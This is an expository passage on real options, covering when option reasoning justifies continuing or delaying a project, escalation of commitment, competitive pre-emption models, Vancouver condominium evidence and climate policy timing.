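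Formal procedures designed to limit commitment can still fail. Many companies use a stage-gate process, in which a project starts small and must pass a review before each new stage. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the former handset maker Sony Ericsson allocated money under such a process. In the early stages, projects were so uncertain that reviewers could hardly disprove a business case. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project and less inclined to update the case. When someone did revise it downwards, the project attracted more attention within the organisation, which appeared to make cancellation less likely.

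Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company. Two companies are too few to show how common the problem is, but they do show how it can arise in a commercial firm that has adopted the recommended safeguards. The first pattern closely matches Adner and Levinthal's claim that nobody can prove failure. The second extends that claim, because proof of failure may become easier to find just as people stop looking for it.

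### Whether thinking in options makes people stop

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured real options over NPV. Denison (2009) asked participants to assess projects by one method or the other. Gnutek reports that those who explicitly used real options were less likely to escalate their commitment and more likely to abandon unprofitable projects. Denison's explanation was that the calculation brings the possibility of abandonment to mind. Poerink's (2013) master's thesis, *Real Options and the Bias of Commitment Escalation*, found the same difference among 64 students with a finance background who played an investment game for money. Students with a stronger aversion to losses escalated more.

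Gnutek's own experiment added a third group that used the payback method, which measures how long a project takes to recover its cost. All three groups had the same information about cash flows, sunk costs and the value of abandoning the project. The real options group again escalated less than the NPV group, but did not differ from the payback group in how readily it abandoned the project. Because the payback method ignores option value, the comparison with NPV may exaggerate what options analysis contributes.

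Options framing may also change the usual advice about who should make the decision. Researchers have repeatedly found that people who helped approve a project are more inclined to stick with it, and the standard remedy is to have somebody new decide whether to continue. McGrath and colleagues also include this separation among their safeguards. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found the opposite across several studies in which people first saw the project described as a real option. When bad news arrived later, those people regarded it as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. Boulding and colleagues conclude that in such cases the firm does better to keep the original decision-maker. The reason is presumably that a newcomer has not spent the first period expecting a particular event to determine whether the project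 continues.

These experiments test only part of Adner and Levinthal's argument. In Poerink's game, for example, the figures in the bad scenario clearly showed that the student should stop, whereas early reviewers at Sony Ericsson had no such figures. The experiments suggest that options framing helps people act on clear bad news, which would lower e. They give little reason to think it helps when the news is ambiguous and the project's aims can change.

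*Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* comes nearer to that situation because it deals with reviews at the start of product development. In one experiment, experienced practitioners were randomly prompted to think either rationally or intuitively before deciding whether a project should proceed. The rational group escalated less, which suggests that a firm can improve its reviews without adopting option valuation.

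### When persistence is justified

Continuing a project after bad news can be rational. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) argue that some apparent escalation is a rational response to the options within a project. In their experiment, managers from 123 firms recognised and valued such options. Poerink cites the study to support the view that options reasoning encourages escalation. But continuing because of a real option is an error only if the option is worth less than it costs to keep. Posen and colleagues quote Coff and Laverty's (2001) warning about the opposite error, that managers may drop options that would have given the firm a competitive advantage.

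Suppose the pilot in the example has brought bad news, and the manager proposes a further test, costing 5, to look for another market in which the project would be worth 150. If the firm finds one, it gains 30 after paying the 120. The test is therefore worth its cost if the chance of success is more than one in six. At one in five, the firm gains 1 on average by continuing. At one in ten, it loses 2. The 10 already spent on the pilot does not enter the calculation. To justify stopping, the firm only has to judge that the chance is below one in six, not prove that the project has failed.

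This answers the logical part of Adner and Levinthal's argument, but not the practical part. They note that in truly novel projects nobody may know the probabilities, so a manager who wants to continue can always say that the chance of success is one in five. The firm can at least require the manager to state, before the test, the chance of success and the result that would end the project. If the test fails, the estimate for the next one should normally fall. A manager who proposes a third and a fourth test at the same odds, with no new evidence, is probably escalating. The firm can also ask whether it would pay for the next step if another company had done the earlier work and offered it the project for free.

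Researchers need similar information, because rates of abandonment do not show whether managers are using options reasoning or escalating their commitment. McGrath and colleagues point out that firms often keep poor investments longer than the NPV rule implies, and they count this as evidence for options reasoning. It can be, since a mine owner may sensibly run at a loss for a while if closing the mine would mean paying to reopen it when prices recover. A better test would compare projects with the same remaining costs, the same prospects and the same amount still to learn. If managers more often continue projects they have already spent more on or approved themselves, they are escalating their commitment, unless the earlier spending or involvement also gave them better information.

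## When option value does not justify delay

Managers can hold on to an option too long by postponing a project that is already worth doing, much as they can by continuing to fund one that is failing. Option value justifies a delay only if the opportunity is likely to remain available and what they learn by waiting is worth more than the delay costs.

### The chance of losing the opportunity

In the example of a project that costs 100 and will be worth 150 or 70, investing now gains 10 on average and waiting a year gains 25. Suppose a rival may take the whole opportunity during that year, which economists call pre-emption. If the chance of this is p, waiting gains 25(1 − p), so the firm should invest now if p exceeds 60%. This assumes the rival is equally likely to enter after good or bad news. A rival that follows the same market will probably enter only after good news, which is when the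 firm would have invested. Waiting is then the worse choice if the overall chance of pre-emption exceeds 30%.

The trigger formula can include the same risk. If the firm loses the opportunity at a rate of h a year, the opportunity must earn an extra return of h for as long as it survives. The last term of the quadratic therefore changes from r to r + h:

0.5 s² b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − (r + h) = 0.

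In the base case, with r and d at 4% and volatility at 20%, the trigger is 2 times the cost. An h of only 4%, which means the opportunity lasts 25 years on average, lowers it to 1.64. An h of 20% raises b from 2 to 4 and lowers the trigger to 1.33. The trigger falls slowly after that. Even if the opportunity lasts only a year on average, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.15 times its cost.

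This formula requires a value for h, which *Competitive Real Options Under Private Information* (Gorno and Iachan, 2019) derives from the rivals' own decisions. In its model, two firms each develop a product in secret, and the first to launch takes the market. A higher rate of defeat lowers the trigger exactly as an equal rise in the discount rate would, which supports the practice of adding a premium to the discount rate for competition. But the premium has a limit, because the highest rate of defeat that can persist in the model is half the square of the ratio of the average yearly gain in a product's value to the standard deviation of that gain. If the standard deviation is twice the average, the limit is 12.5% a year.

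The threat also changes over time. If a strong rival would have launched by now and nobody has, the rival is probably weaker than the firm feared, and the firm can wait longer. The triggers in the model always lie between the zero-NPV level and the level that a firm without rivals would choose. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* gives the same range for firms that do not know their competitors' costs.

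### Rivals with the same option

Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes the most extreme case. Two identical firms can invest, and whichever invests first gets everything. If one firm plans to invest when the project is worth 200, its rival does better to invest at 199, which gives the original firm a reason to invest at 198. This undercutting continues until the project's value barely covers its cost, so the NPV rule is correct in this case.

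Usually the second firm can still enter, but on worse terms. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) sets out the standard model of this case. To illustrate it with the base-case numbers, suppose a factory costs 100 and a firm alone in the market earns twice what each firm earns once both have built. A firm with no rival would build when its income reached 8 a year, which makes the factory worth 200. With a rival, the second firm to build also waits until it would earn 8 a year, but the first builds when it would earn only 5.33.

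At that point, leading and following are equally attractive. The leader gains 11.1 after subtracting the income it will lose when the other firm enters, and the follower's option is also worth 11.1. Waiting still has some value for both firms, but a firm without a rival would value the same opportunity at 44.4, twice the two rivals' combined 22.2.

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, considers several identical firms that can each add capacity in small steps, and concludes that competition leads them to invest very near the zero-NPV threshold. Steg (2009), in *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly*, derives the formula for the case where demand has a constant price elasticity α, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity sold by about α%. With n firms, the price at which they add capacity is

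αn/(αn − 1) × the price at which a new unit of capacity has zero NPV.

New capacity lowers the market price for every firm. A firm with 1/n of the market bears 1/n of the lost revenue, so an extra unit earns it the price times 1 − 1/(αn), where α is the price elasticity of demand. The firm expands when that amount reaches the break-even price.

| Number of firms | Entry price as a multiple of break-even, α = 1.5 | Entry price as a multiple of break-even, α = 2 |
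|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

These multiples do not depend on volatility. They are the ordinary mark-ups of firms with market power. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report Novy-Marx's objection that the option values in Grenadier's model are merely the extra profits of an oligopoly.

### Why competitive firms also wait

Volatility raises the break-even price itself. Suppose a factory costs 100 and earns 4 a year, the interest rate is 4%, and the product's price has no trend. A simple NPV calculation values the factory at 100, so building it appears to break even. But whenever the price rises far enough, other firms will build too and stop it from rising further. When demand falls, nothing supports the price as strongly, because firms can't recover their money by dismantling factories. The factory will earn less than 4 a year on average, and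 a firm that builds it will lose money.

In the base case, competitive firms enter only when a factory would earn 8 a year. A firm that ignored future entry would then value the factory at 200, but because entry caps income at 8, the factory is worth exactly 100. Leahy (1993) established this result for perfect competition. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) gives the entry price as b/(b − 1) times the income that would cover the cost if nobody else entered. The same multiple applies to an investor with an exclusive opportunity.

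The investor with the exclusive opportunity waits because waiting is valuable, but the competitive firm's option to wait is worth nothing, and it holds back because building earlier would lose money. A firm that has already allowed for its rivals' entry in its NPV forecast would therefore count the same risk twice if it demanded a further margin for option value. An economist who sees competitive firms delaying investment also can't conclude that they have valuable options.

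### How much value survives competition

Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, found a flaw in Grenadier's account. The firms in his model commit at the start to plans that respond to demand but not to one another's investments. If firms can react, any firm can invest slightly sooner and take the growth that the others were waiting for. Back and Paulsen identify an equilibrium in which all firms follow the simple NPV rule and the option to delay has no value. A few firms can therefore be enough to eliminate option value, which makes competition even more damaging to it than Grenadier thought.

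Steg's 2024 paper shows that the outcome depends on how the firms react. If two firms both invest whenever the price passes a fixed level, the only equilibrium is the zero-NPV one. But they can preserve some option value if the price at which they expand falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that expands too early then also brings forward its rival's investment, which lowers future prices and makes the early move unprofitable. In the most profitable version, two equal firms first expand at Grenadier's two-firm price, and the required price falls towards break-even as they grow.

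Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, also finds equilibria in which two firms react to each other and keep Grenadier's prices, or even share a monopolist's profits. He does not say which equilibrium to expect. To value an option to wait, an analyst therefore needs to know both how many competitors the firm has and what they would do if it moved first.

These models assume identical firms that expand smoothly, which describes many industries poorly. Novy-Marx (2003), in a draft of *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an empty city lot whose owner is considering a thirty-storey office tower. The owner of the fifteen-storey apartment building next door is not a serious competitor, because building a tower there would mean demolishing the apartments and losing the rent. That owner may compete years later, if the city grows enough to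 need a sixty-storey building. The published version, Novy-Marx (2007), concludes that such differences between firms keep option values high even in a competitive industry, and that firms sensibly pass up some projects with a positive NPV.

Rivalry can even lengthen delay. In Weeds's main model, two firms can start research towards the same patent, but starting first does not guarantee winning, because discovery is partly luck. If one firm starts, the other may follow immediately, and both then pay for research when only one can win the patent. Each may therefore wait longer than a firm with no rival would. This joint waiting happens only under some conditions, and greater uncertainty makes it more likely. Under other conditions, one firm starts early and the rival follows later.

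Adding a competitor can also delay the first investment. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe work by Bouis and others on a market that three firms can enter. The threat of a third entrant makes the second firm enter sooner, so that it has more time before the third arrives. The first firm then expects a shorter monopoly and has less reason to hurry. It invests later than it would with only one rival, but still earlier than it would with none.

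### Condominiums in Vancouver

In *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) tested these ideas on 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated how the chance that a developer would build on a site in a given month varied with neighbourhood prices and their volatility. A one-standard-deviation rise in volatility cut the chance of building by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices.

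Risk aversion alone could explain this result, as it could for the Italian manufacturers. Bulan and colleagues therefore separated the risk that moves with the stock market from the risk specific to local property, and counted the potential competitors near each site. Competition had little direct effect on building, but it weakened the effect of local risk, which had virtually no influence on timing for the 5% of developments with the most potential competitors nearby. Real options theory predicts this pattern, because a developer whose rivals may build first has less to gain by waiting. Risk aversion alone doesn't predict it, because a developer's aversion to risk shouldn't depend on the number of rivals.

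This is good evidence that developers respond to option value and that competition can remove it. It also limits how far the zero-NPV result applies, because local risk stopped mattering only where potential competitors were most numerous. One weakness is the measure of competition, which counts nearby projects that developers later built. Developers at the time could only guess at that number, and areas with a lot of later building may have differed in other ways.

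### What a case for delay has to state

Even a firm without rivals can wait too long, because the investment rule says to invest once the project's value reaches the trigger. Suppose a project costs 100 and is already worth 300, well above the base-case trigger of 200. Waiting another year to "keep the option open" forgoes 12 in income and saves 4 in interest, a net loss of about 8. The wait would help only if the project lost about two-thirds of its value within the year, which almost never happens at 20% volatility.

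Anyone who defends a delay by its option value should say what they expect to learn, by when, which finding would change the decision, and what they will lose by waiting. Any of these answers can show that the delay is unjustified. For example, if the uncertainty is endogenous, meaning that only the firm's own actions can resolve it, the firm learns nothing by waiting.

The finding also has to be able to change the decision. Suppose the project that costs 100 will be worth either 150 or 105. The firm is still very uncertain about its profit, which may be 50 or 5, but it should invest in either case. Waiting and investing now both gain 27.5 on average, so the option value is zero. Managers who cite "uncertainty" as a reason to wait often don't check whether resolving it could change their decision.

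The timing of the news matters just as much. If the news in the original example takes ten years to arrive and the discount rate is 10%, the average gain of 25 from waiting is worth only 9.6 today, so the firm should invest immediately and gain 10. Setting a date by which the firm expects the news also exposes repeated postponement. If the date passes without the news, the firm should make the case for waiting again from the beginning, with a lower estimate of how quickly it will learn, because otherwise it could justify waiting forever by expecting to know more next year.

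Some evidence suggests that people value open options for reasons unrelated to what they might learn. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Shin and Ariely ran four experiments with a computer game in which players earned money by clicking inside rooms behind several doors. Players had a limited number of clicks, and changing rooms used some of them. When doors would disappear if neglected, players spent more effort and money on keeping them open, even if the rooms behind them held little interest. Neither experience with the game nor information about the payoffs removed this tendency. The last experiment suggested that players disliked losing a door more than they wanted flexibility.

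Firms can make a mistake much like that of the players in the computer game. Barnett (2003), in *Falling off the Fence?*, raised the problem of firms that use real options to avoid committing. Each small stake looks cheap by itself. Suppose a firm keeps a stake in each of five competing technologies, at a cost of 4 a year each, and expects to gain 50 from whichever one wins. The stakes cost 20 a year together, so the firm loses money if the winner takes more than two and a half years to emerge. A manager who reviews the stakes one at a time, comparing each cost of 4 with a possible gain of 50, may never notice the combined cost.

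### Climate policy

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale when they decide how quickly to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back development that permanently damages the environment, even for a decision-maker indifferent to risk. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains why option value gives reasons both to wait and to act on climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions is largely unrecoverable, which favours waiting until the damage is better known, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so there is also reason to act before more of it builds up.

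Suppose, using the numbers from the first example, that a programme costs 100 and prevents damage of 150 if climate change proves severe or 70 if it proves mild, with equal probability. Acting now gains 10 on average. A government that waits to find out saves the 100 in the mild case, but emissions continue in the meantime. If they cause damage of L in the severe case that no later programme can prevent, waiting gains (50 − L)/2 on average. Acting now is better if L is more than 30, which is one-fifth of the damage that acting now would prevent in the severe case.

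Much therefore depends on whether later governments can make up for the delay. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that the permanence of emissions restricts a later government only if it would want to take more carbon out of the air than it emits. If it could catch up by cutting emissions faster, L is only the harm done in the meantime plus the extra cost of the faster cuts. This is the best argument for patience. It is stronger if clean technology is getting cheaper, and weaker if severe warming would cause losses that no later cut could reverse, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

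Supporters of delay also have to say when the information will arrive. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. A government that had decided in 1979 to wait for a narrower estimate would have waited four decades. Waiting would also have delayed learning about the cost of clean energy, because engineers learn this partly by building it.

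None of this shows that every expensive programme should start at once. A government worried about spending too much can begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as a subsidy it can withdraw, and delay the large construction projects whose value depends most on how severe the damage turns out to be.
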